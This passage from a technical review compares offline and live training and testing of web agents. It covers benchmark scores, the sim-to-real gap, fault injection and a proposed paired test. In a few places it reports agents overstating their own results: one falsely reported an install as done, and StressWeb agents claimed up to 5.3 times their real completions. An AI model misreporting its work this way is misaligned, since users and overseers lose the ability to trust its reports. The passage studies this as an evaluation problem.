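| Rounds of training | 90, then 50 | 100 |
| Version of WebVoyager | 595 tasks | 643 tasks |
| Judge for WebVoyager | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| Blocked tasks | A browser service solves CAPTCHAs | Excluded from the score |
| WebVoyager score | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web score | 67.0% | 70.4% |

The scores for OpenWebRL-4B come from Yang and colleagues' paper, so the two agents were tested at different times. On WebVoyager, the tasks also differed. Yang and colleagues used a version in which other researchers had removed infeasible tasks and updated outdated ones, while *WebHarbor* describes the original 643 tasks and excludes invalid attempts. Changing the judge alone can also move a score by several points.

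The exclusions matter most on Online-Mind2Web, where *WebHarbor* found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks. If the same share was blocked in the final test, WebHarbor-4B's 70.4% would mean about 131 successes on 186 of the 300 tasks. Counting every blocked task as a failure would lower its score to about 44%, but that would be unfair to WebHarbor-4B because OpenWebRL-4B had help with CAPTCHAs. The true difference between the agents could lie almost anywhere between the differences implied by these two scores, depending on how WebHarbor-4B would have done on the blocked sites.

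Comparing the models on the 139 shared tasks would avoid this problem. *WebHarbor* reports WebHarbor-4B's lead over the SFT model on those tasks, but not its lead over OpenWebRL-4B, the figure needed to answer the question for them. The paper's significance tests comparing WebHarbor-4B with OpenWebRL-4B use two offline test sets.

Even without the exclusions, the 3.4-point lead on Online-Mind2Web would be too small to rule out chance. With 300 tasks per agent, its confidence interval runs from about −4 to 11 points. The 7.1-point lead on WebVoyager is harder to explain by chance, but training details unrelated to the websites can have an effect of that size. Yang and colleagues' agent scored 7.4 points lower on WebVoyager when they used a limit of 30 steps throughout training instead of starting with 15, and 5.2 points lower when they replaced GPT-4.1 with their own smaller judge during training.

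*WebHarbor* changed the step limit along with the websites, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The group also trained only one model because of limited computing resources. A second run from the same starting point might have produced a lead of a different size, or no lead.

The comparison makes it hard to defend the claim that an agent must practise on live websites to do well on them. WebHarbor-4B trained on about as many tasks as its counterpart but about a sixth as many sites, none of them live, and there is no sign that it did much worse on the live tasks it could reach. It may still be worse at handling CAPTCHAs and refusals, which its RL practice did not include and the scoring leaves out.

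A better test would be fairly simple to run, since the *WebHarbor* team already has both models. It could have them attempt the same tasks on the same days through the same browser service, and send the results to one judge without saying which agent produced them. The main difficulty is the number of tasks. If the agents disagree on a quarter of the tasks, then having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points requires about

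$$n \approx 0.25\left(\frac{2.8}{0.034}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}700$$

tasks, more than five times as many as Online-Mind2Web contains. Combining several live test sets would help, as would repeating each task. Differences of 10 points would need only about 200 tasks, so a test of ordinary size could at least show whether one kind of training is much better than the other.

### Recorded sites or generated sites

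Kar and colleagues are the only group here to have trained the same model separately on recorded and generated sites. These are the results for their 8-billion-parameter model, with one attempt per task:

| Live test set | Untrained | Recorded sites only | Generated sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
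| Average | 24.8% | 33.8% | 35.6% |

Training on generated sites worked better on two of the three live sets. The two approaches were effectively level on DeepShop, where recorded sites led by less than the standard deviation of the generated-site score. On average, the difference was less than 2 points.

The generated sites did surprisingly well, given that no real company designed their pages and they have no servers, possibly because they allow more detours than recordings do and more tasks that change something on the site. Recorded shops have real, cluttered product pages, which may be why they did about as well on DeepShop.

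The generated sites' advantage on Online-Mind2Web may come partly from the experiment's design, because only those sites target skills taken from that test set. But training on them also gave a 3.3-point advantage on WebTailBench, which was not used to choose the skills.

Kar and colleagues tried training the agent on several mixtures of the two kinds of site, but none improved on the results, even though combining them should have given the agent the strengths of both. They suggest that a better-designed order of training might help, but they haven't yet shown that it does.

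It is unclear whether the paper's best agent trained on recorded sites. The training set-up lists 10,000 tasks on recorded sites and 10,000 on generated ones, but the finished agent's main scores on all three live sets are identical to those for training on generated sites only. A mixture could have given exactly the same scores, but more likely the main results come from the agent trained on generated sites alone. In that case, the recordings did not contribute to the best live scores.

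The recorded-only agent still gained 9 points on average over the untrained model, although some of that presumably came from SFT, which the generated-only agent also had. A group that already has recordings can expect to benefit from training on them, but these results give little reason to choose recordings over generated sites when starting from nothing.

The experiment also leaves out rebuilt copies of particular websites, such as *WebHarbor*'s. Copies take far more human work to build than generated sites, so it would be useful to know whether the same model learns more from them. Comparing scores from the separate projects can't show this because their models, browsers and rules for blocked tasks differ.

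### The skills that carry over

An agent could improve on live websites by getting better at clicking in the right place or at deciding what to do. Kar and colleagues tested the first possibility with three sets of tasks in which a model only has to locate an element on a screen. Training changed the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by less than 1 point on each, for example from 93.95% to 94.50% on ScreenSpot-v2. They conclude that the live gains came from better navigation.

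Zhang and colleagues looked for more specific changes in behaviour on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop applications. They selected tasks that the untrained model failed in every run and the trained model completed in every run. In one, the agent had to change a code editor's language to Arabic. The untrained model scrolled through part of the list, decided that Arabic wasn't available and stopped after five steps. The trained model typed "Arabic", scrolled, cleared the box and tried again until it found the option.

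In another task, the agent had to install Spotify. The untrained model searched for it in the software centre and then reported the task as done, while the trained model clicked "Install", entered the password and waited for the installation to finish. A third task was to attach a file to an email. The untrained model attached it in four steps, but then kept reopening the file picker until it ran out of steps.

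These are hand-picked successes, so they don't show how often such improvements occur, but they suggest why training on generated sites can help even when the designs are unrealistic. Persisting, finishing a task and noticing when it is stuck in a loop are skills that depend very little on what a page looks like, so an agent can practise them on an invented pharmacy or bookshop.

### Results on other offline environments

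Some generalisation tests use offline sites that the agent wasn't trained on. They can show that the agent learned more than the quirks of its training sites, but they don't involve changing pages or bot detection, so they aren't evidence of transfer to live websites.

Chae and colleagues trained agents on 97 copied websites from their VeriEnv collection, excluding any site that appeared in their test sets. They then tested the agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on WebArena's self-hosted sites. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, a gain of 10 tasks, and the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 9.1 points, or 15 tasks. The first gain could be partly luck, but the second is unlikely to be.

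Training Qwen3-4B on two other datasets lowered its score in the same test. The drop was 4.2 points with Synatra, a set of demonstrations that a language model generated from written tutorials, and 1.8 points with ADP.

Chae and colleagues also tested their agents on Online-Mind2Web and report that they generalise to its live tasks. However, results from Yang and colleagues give some reason for caution about the training method. They fine-tuned an agent on its own successful attempts, much as VeriEnv does, but on live websites. Its success rate on live tasks steadily declined and eventually fell below 30%, while that of the agent trained with RL rose above 50%. VeriEnv's more reliable checks may prevent such a decline, but the two projects differ in too many ways to tell.

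The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained also improved on tasks beyond websites. Their success rate rose from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld and from 6.4% to 10.3% on MobileWorld, a test of phone agents. Within OSWorld, success rose from 22.9% to 36.9% in the Chrome browser but barely changed in LibreOffice Impress, a program for making slides.

Three other projects give little evidence about transfer to live websites. According to *WebHarbor*, AutoWebWorld hasn't released a trained model, so other researchers can't run one on the same live test as the agents above. *MintAct*'s agent also trains on phones and desktops, so a good live score wouldn't show how much the website training contributed. The comparisons described earlier between WebAnything's copies and the real pages measure how closely they match, not how much an agent learns from the copies.

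*WebHarbor*'s tests on WebArena are more informative because they include tasks that live test sets avoid. On the 226 tasks mentioned earlier, WebHarbor-4B completed only six more than the SFT model. In a harder version, where the agents had to log in themselves instead of starting with an open session, WebHarbor-4B completed 26.1% and the SFT model 21.2%, a difference of 11 tasks. Practising logins may explain the larger lead, but WebHarbor-4B did worse than the SFT model on WebArena's discussion forum, completing only one of 26 tasks in the login version while the SFT model completed three.

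The live-trained OpenWebRL-4B did worse than the SFT model on both the standard and login versions of WebArena. It also did worse on *WebHarbor*'s own test set, with a success rate of 19.7% according to the verifiers, compared with 29.1% for the SFT model. *WebHarbor* reports large leads over OpenWebRL-4B on logins and tasks that change data, but part of each lead may come from the live-trained agent's decline.

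Agents can safely practise bookings, purchases and account changes on controllable sites, but no live test has checked whether these skills transfer. The live results so far cover almost none of these actions. Of the 139 shared tasks on Online-Mind2Web, 128 only require the agent to find information.

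## Finding and reducing the differences between offline and live results

Live tests leave out most bookings, purchases and account changes, so an offline score is often the only evidence of how well an agent handles them. Researchers can judge how far to trust that score by checking whether offline scores predict live ones on tasks that are safe to run in both settings. Few projects have published such comparisons, and the results are mixed.

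### Whether an offline score predicts a live one

*WebHarbor* gives scores for four agents on live WebVoyager and on its copies of the same websites:

| Agent | Live websites | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 points |

Every agent scored higher on the copies than on the live sites, and the four ranked in the same order on both. *WebHarbor* describes this as strong consistency, but four agents are weak evidence. Four agents can finish in 24 different orders, so a random order would match the live one about 4% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but some agreement is expected anyway, since an agent that can't read a page will fail on both.

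Knowing how close the relationship is would be more useful, but four agents are too few to establish that. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.80, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.7 to almost 1. With 12 agents, the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.4 to 0.9.

The copies also made GPT-5.1 look closer to Qwen3-VL-235B than it was on the live websites. It was 1.7 points behind offline but 10.5 points behind live, so anyone choosing between the two from the offline scores would have thought the choice hardly mattered.

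The live and offline runs may also have been done separately. Qwen3-VL-4B's live score of 52.6% is identical to one that *WebHarbor* elsewhere takes from Yang and colleagues' paper. If it is the same result, the live and offline runs may have differed in browser set-up, judge and version of WebVoyager, as well as in the websites.

The results from *WebFactory* are less encouraging:

| Model | Offline tasks that require actions | Offline questions | Live tasks |
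|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVL2.5-3B | 18.3% | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 22.3% | 39.5% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 68.2% | 64.6% | 37.0% |
| WebFactory-3B | 71.8% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

GUI-R1 completed more than twice as many offline tasks as GPT-4o, but slightly fewer live ones. The live difference was only about two tasks out of 90, so the two models performed about equally on live sites. But GUI-R1's offline lead of more than 40 points is too large to have disappeared by chance.

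The live tasks were different, though, and may have suited GPT-4o better. The model may also have benefited from training data about Amazon, Airbnb and Booking. The experiment can't separate either possibility from the effect of using live sites.

WARC-Bench lets researchers compare agents on generated and recorded sites, both offline. Of the 15 agents that Srivastava and colleagues tested on the development tasks, 14 scored 2.6 to 23.7 points lower on recordings of real websites than on generated pages. The exception, GPT-4o, scored 7.9% on the generated pages and 14.5% on the recordings.

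Real pages may be harder than generated ones, but the choice of tasks affected the results at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.0 completed 84.3% of the development tasks on generated pages and 81.7% of the development tasks on recorded pages, a drop of 2.6 percentage points. It completed only 64.8% of the final test tasks, which also use recordings, a further drop of 16.9 points.

Generated sites can also exaggerate progress. Srivastava and colleagues trained two models with RL on generated tasks, and both improved by similar amounts on generated development tasks. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 9.4 points and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.5. On recorded development tasks, the larger model gained 7.8 points and the smaller one gained nothing, although the smaller one did gain 1.8 points on the final test.

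*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) could have allowed a better comparison. Its 870 data-analysis tasks use 29 live websites, and it also packages a subset of those sites to run offline. Reviewers checked that the tasks could be solved in both forms, but the paper gives agents' scores only for the live websites.

Offline tests can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best agents. GPT-6 Astra passes about 95% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks according to the judge but 83–87% according to the verifier. It led GPT-5.5 by 5.0 points according to the judge and 3.3 according to the verifier when both used the agent software OpenCode. With 306 tasks, a lead of 3.3 points could be due to chance. *WebHarbor* reports no live score for either model, so its results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra is also close to the maximum score on live websites.

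### A definition of the gap

Robotics engineers have a similar problem when they train a controller in a simulator and then run it on a real machine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose using the same framework for agents based on large AI models. For an agent $\pi$, they define the gap as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ is the agent's score in the simulation and $\psi_r$ is its score on the same measure in the real environment. A positive gap means that the offline score is too optimistic. In the WebHarbor comparison, the gap is 18.8 points for GPT-5.1 and 4.4 for Orchard-4B.

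Rearranging the definition for two agents, $A$ and $B$, gives

$$\psi_r(A) - \psi_r(B) = \big[\psi_s(A) - \psi_s(B)\big] - \big[G(A) - G(B)\big]$$

If two agents have the same gap between offline and live scores, the offline test gives the right difference between them, even if it overstates both scores by 10 points. Unequal gaps distort the comparison. Orchard-4B led GPT-5.1 by 3.8 points on the copies, but its gap was 14.4 points smaller, so it led by 18.2 points on the live sites. If its gap had been 14.4 points larger than GPT-5.1's, GPT-5.1 would have led on the live sites.

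Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to four elements: the agent's observations, its actions, the transitions between states, and the reward. Their examples mostly come from agents that call software tools, so the scheme needs adjusting for websites. When a click does nothing, it is hard to tell a failed action from an unexpected transition, so the table below combines the two. The table also adds the choice of tasks, because a score is an average over the tasks chosen.

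| Source of the gap | Elements in Liu and colleagues' scheme | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Observation | A fixed, tidy page | Advertisements, redesigns and personalised content |
| How the site responds | Action and transition | Quick, reliable responses and an open session | Delays, errors, logins and blocks |
| Which tasks the researchers set | None | Tasks that fit the site's data | Tasks that may have expired, mostly questions |
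| How the researchers judge success | Reward | Inspection of the database | A model's reading of the screenshots |

### How much each cause can matter

An agent's observations include the user's request as well as the page. Liu and colleagues report a study of tool calling in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the requests were in Chinese instead of English. Models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered values in Chinese where the software expected English. A web agent could make the same mistake in the search box of an English-language shop, and a test with only English requests would not reveal it.

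Automatic login can raise an agent's score. In *WebHarbor*'s login version of WebArena, the success rates of four small models were 1.8 to 4.9 points lower than in the standard version. A real login could lower success rates further, since it may involve a code sent to the user's phone.

The choice of tasks can matter far more than either. Browser Use, an agent running on GPT-4o, completes about 80% of WebVoyager's tasks but only 12.9% of those that Hsu and colleagues wrote. Both tests use live websites, so going offline cannot explain the difference of nearly 70 points. The new tasks often require an agent to collect figures from several pages and analyse them. A low live score after a high offline one may therefore only mean that the live tasks were harder.

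The method of judging can also create an apparent gap. In *WebHarbor*, the judge's and verifier's scores for GPT-6 Astra differ by 8.7 points, about twice the difference between Orchard-4B's scores on the copies and on the live websites.

The software that connects a model to the browser can have an even larger effect. According to the verifier, GPT-5.5 passed 26.9% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks with a simple program for clicking and typing, and 79.7% with OpenCode. GPT-4.1's pass rate fell from 26.4% to 1.0% with the same change. We would learn very little about the websites by comparing an offline score from one program with a live score from the other.

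### Adding faults to an offline site

Fault injection means deliberately making a site slow, unreliable or distracting. Researchers can run a task on the normal site, then run it again with one fault added and attribute the change in score to that fault.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, did this with 149 tasks on ten generated sites. They tested eight models under seven conditions and counted how many checkpoints the agents passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. These are the averages:

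| Condition | Change to the site | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 53.9% |
| Page-code noise | Decoy elements and broken-up text in the code | 49.8% |
| Distorted layout | Changed text sizes, rotated elements and shifted positions | 45.8% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail 35% of the time | 46.1% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Double-click rule, with a notice | Some single clicks no longer work, and the page explains the change | 31.3% |
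| Double-click rule, without a notice | The same change, with no explanation | 26.2% |

(The text of the paper gives 54.3% for the clean sites, but the eight scores in its table average 53.9%.)

Human testers passed every checkpoint under every condition. They averaged 7.0 steps on the clean sites and 10.3 when actions failed at random. Repeating each failed action until it worked would take about $7/0.65 \approx 10.8$ steps, so the testers seem to have done little more than retry failed actions.

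The agents averaged 62 steps on the clean sites and 91 under the unexplained double-click rule, which left them much less room to recover before the 100-step limit. Some may have understood the problem but run out of steps. Testing with a higher limit would show how much of the drop comes from slow progress and how much from never finding the solution.

The faults also revealed differences between models that didn't appear on the clean sites. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% and 55.5% on the clean sites, but when they had to follow a notice to double-click, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.0% of the checkpoints and GPT-5.2 only 29.0%. Reading and following unexpected instructions is a useful skill on live websites, and a site that always behaves normally can't test it.

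Agents were also poor at recognising their own failures. In the worst case, an agent claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as it really had.

These drops are not estimates of the gap between offline and live scores. Few live websites ignore a third of all clicks, and even fewer require a double-click to follow a link. Bai, Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each fault, and milder faults would presumably have produced smaller drops. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may handle these faults better.

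*PrimBench* includes faults that resemble everyday failures more closely. It has 519 tasks on seven sites modelled on services such as Gmail and Booking.com, with 530 disturbed variants. The faults can enter at four points:

- the data, before the session starts, for example a phishing email in the inbox
- the server, for example a list with its order shuffled
- the network, for example a slow response or an error message
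- the browser, for example a click that does nothing the first time.

In one variant, an agent must star an email, but the server rejects the first two requests with error 503 (service temporarily unavailable) and accepts the third. An agent that clicks once and reports success scores zero, because the verifier checks the server's data. In another kind of variant, the site displays "Saved" but discards the change, which the agent can discover by reloading the page.

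Each fault uses a stored seed, so it occurs the same way on every run. The designers also require that a competent agent can notice each fault and work around it with a limited number of extra actions. One fault, a nearly invisible layer that absorbs clicks, seems to be a borderline case. An agent can't see the layer, but it can notice that its clicks do nothing and press Escape.

*PrimBench* labels each fault with one of seven abilities, including patience, exploration and verification. If an agent does well on the normal task but fails when the response is slow, its developers might look for ways to teach patience. The documentation also says that such a failure can't be attributed to more than one ability. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) also uses seven abilities as labels, but it labels each fault by the ability that recovery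 mainly requires and says that an agent may need several. This is more realistic, because an agent might wait patiently for a slow page and then misread it.

Faults that interrupt a save can also lead to duplicates. If the server stores a hotel reservation but the confirmation page never arrives, an agent that tries again without first checking the list of reservations may book a second room. The verifier therefore has to count the reservations.

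The same faults could be useful in training. As with random seeds, all attempts in a group should meet the same fault. The faults should also be fairly rare, or the agent may learn to wait and repeat actions when nothing is wrong. Neither *StressWeb* nor *PrimBench* trains agents on disturbed sites and then tests them on live ones, so this remedy is plausible but unproven.

### Testing and training on several versions of a site

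An accurate copy becomes outdated when the real website changes its design. *TimeWarp* measures how much design changes can affect agents' scores. It has three offline sites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop), each with six interfaces based on different periods of web design. For example, one early version has its search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern version of the shop has pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 task goals stay the same, so differences in scores should come mainly from the interface.

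Agents that worked from text handled the changes better. Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% across the six versions when it read the page's HTML, and from 2.6% to 21.4% when it saw screenshots with labels on the clickable elements. A redesign often changes a page's appearance much more than its underlying text, which puts the many agents that rely on screenshots at a disadvantage. Human testers completed about 97% of the tasks.

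*TimeWarp* also tested whether training on several versions helps an agent with one it has never seen. These are some of the results for Qwen-3 4B, which read a text outline of each page and learned by imitating a stronger agent:

| Versions used in training | Success on version 1 (early web) | Success on version 5 (modern) | Success on version 6 (minimal, never used in this training) |
|---|---|---|---|
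| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 alone hardly helped on that version and cut the success rate on version 5 almost in half. An agent trained on one copy of a website could therefore perform worse after a redesign than an untrained agent. Training on five versions raised the score on the unseen sixth version by 6.7 points.

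Part of this gain may come from the amount of data, because five versions supply about five times as many trajectories as one. Not every model benefited. A variant of Qwen-3 4B that writes out longer reasoning scored 29.5% on version 6 without training and 27.9% after training on the other five. Llama-3.1 8B improved from 0.8% to 26.2%, but it could hardly do the tasks before training.

To avoid the work of collecting demonstrations by hand for every version of a site, *TimeWarp* has a language model draft a plan for each task, which a person corrects using only one version. The plan describes what to find and in what order, without specifying buttons. A stronger agent follows it on all six versions to produce the trajectories. This worked for 757 of 768 training tasks. When a real website changes, researchers could reuse the old plans to collect trajectories on an updated copy.

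They should probably keep the older trajectories in the training set. When *TimeWarp* trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, their performance on version 6 fell. An agent trained only on each new design could also get worse on earlier designs, which would be a problem if the users' other websites still look like those.

Old website designs are only a partial substitute for future ones. Next year's shopping sites are unlikely to look like those of the early web, and real companies also change prices, rules and checkout procedures. *TimeWarp* provides stronger evidence that training on one design is risky than that training on five old designs is enough.

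### Varying the site during training

Using several interfaces is a form of domain randomisation, one of the methods from robotics that Liu and colleagues recommend. Instead of trying to make one perfect simulator, engineers train in many slightly different ones. If $\xi$ stands for all the settings of a site, the aim is to find an agent that does well on average over a distribution $P$ of settings:

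$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\big[\psi_s(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

For the Lisbon hotel task, $\xi$ could include the order of the hotels, their prices, the position of the filters, the delay after each click and whether a cookie notice appears. If these vary enough during training, a live website may be as familiar to the agent as another training site.

The difficulty is choosing $P$. If every simulated delay is between one and two seconds, the agent gets no practice with a page that takes ten. But training becomes slow if half the pages take ten seconds, and the agent may learn to wait too long. Researchers could time a few thousand page loads on live websites and reproduce the same mix of delays offline. *PrimBench* supports something similar with a setting that specifies the median delay and the delays that only 5% and 1% of responses exceed.

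Liu and colleagues also recommend grounding, in which engineers use real data to correct the simulator's transitions. With a copied shop, they might run the same search on both sites and adjust the copy's ranking rule until the results match more closely. This takes more work than random variation, but it can correct a systematic error. For example, if the real shop always puts sponsored products first, shuffling the copy's results wouldn't help much.

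Changing a site's data can also change the correct answers. If Baixa's price rises above Graça's, Graça becomes the cheapest hotel that meets the conditions, and a verifier with the old answer will reward the wrong choice. The program that varies the data should recompute the answer each time to avoid the kind of mismatch that caused most of VeriEnv's verifier errors.

### A paired test

The most direct way to measure the gap is to have the same agent attempt the same tasks on a live website and on its copy. A practical test could work as follows:

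1. Choose tasks that are safe on the live website, and have a person complete each one on both sites on the same day. Remove any task that has expired or has different correct answers on the two sites.
2. Use the same model, agent software, window size and step limit on both sites, and run the live and offline attempts within a few days of each other.
3. Give the same LLM judge the screenshots from both, without telling it which are live. Run the offline verifier as well, but report its results separately.
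4. Record whether each attempt succeeded, failed because of the agent, ran into a block, or met a page that didn't work.
5. Run each task at least twice on the offline site.

Suppose that an agent attempts 200 tasks in this way, with the following results:

| Outcome | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 150 | 110 |
| Agent error | 50 | 40 |
| Blocked by the website | 0 | 38 |
| Page not working | 0 | 12 |

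The success rate is 75% offline and 55% live, so the gap is 20 points, or 40 tasks. But only 150 of the 200 tasks ran properly on the live websites. If the agent completed 117 of those 150 tasks offline, its success rates on them are 78% offline and 73% live. Of the 40 lost successes, 33 were then on tasks that were blocked or broken, and 7 were on the rest. In that case, better access to the websites would raise this agent's live success rate more than better training sites would.

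The remaining difference of 7 tasks may be due to chance. Suppose the agent completed 17 of the 150 tasks only offline and 10 only live. The test used earlier gives $z = 7/\sqrt{27} \approx 1.3$, which is below 1.96, so the difference isn't statistically significant. If the first and second offline runs also differ on about 27 tasks, the offline and live results differ no more than the agent's results normally vary between runs.

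The 17 tasks that the agent completed only offline are still worth examining because they may expose specific faults that the builders could fix. For example, a date picker might work differently on the copy, or the live search might return more results.

An agent's own behaviour can trigger a block, so a blocked task may still be the agent's error. To check, evaluators could have a simple script open the same page at the same time, using the same browser service and a similar network address. If the website blocks the script too, the agent probably wasn't responsible. If it blocks only the agent, the task should stay in the agent's score.

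Tasks that place orders or change accounts are harder to pair, but researchers could intercept the final request on the live website, as ClawBench does. For a hotel booking, they could then compare the hotel, dates and number of guests in that request with those in the reservation on the copy.

The results of a paired test become outdated as the websites change, so researchers should repeat a small test every month or two. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, each live score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank similar agents but precise enough to detect a major redesign or a sudden increase in blocking.

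Because the offline copy doesn't change, the offline score helps to explain any drop in the live score. If only the live score falls, the likely cause is the live website. If both scores fall, the likely cause is a change in the agent or its software, such as a company updating the model behind its service.
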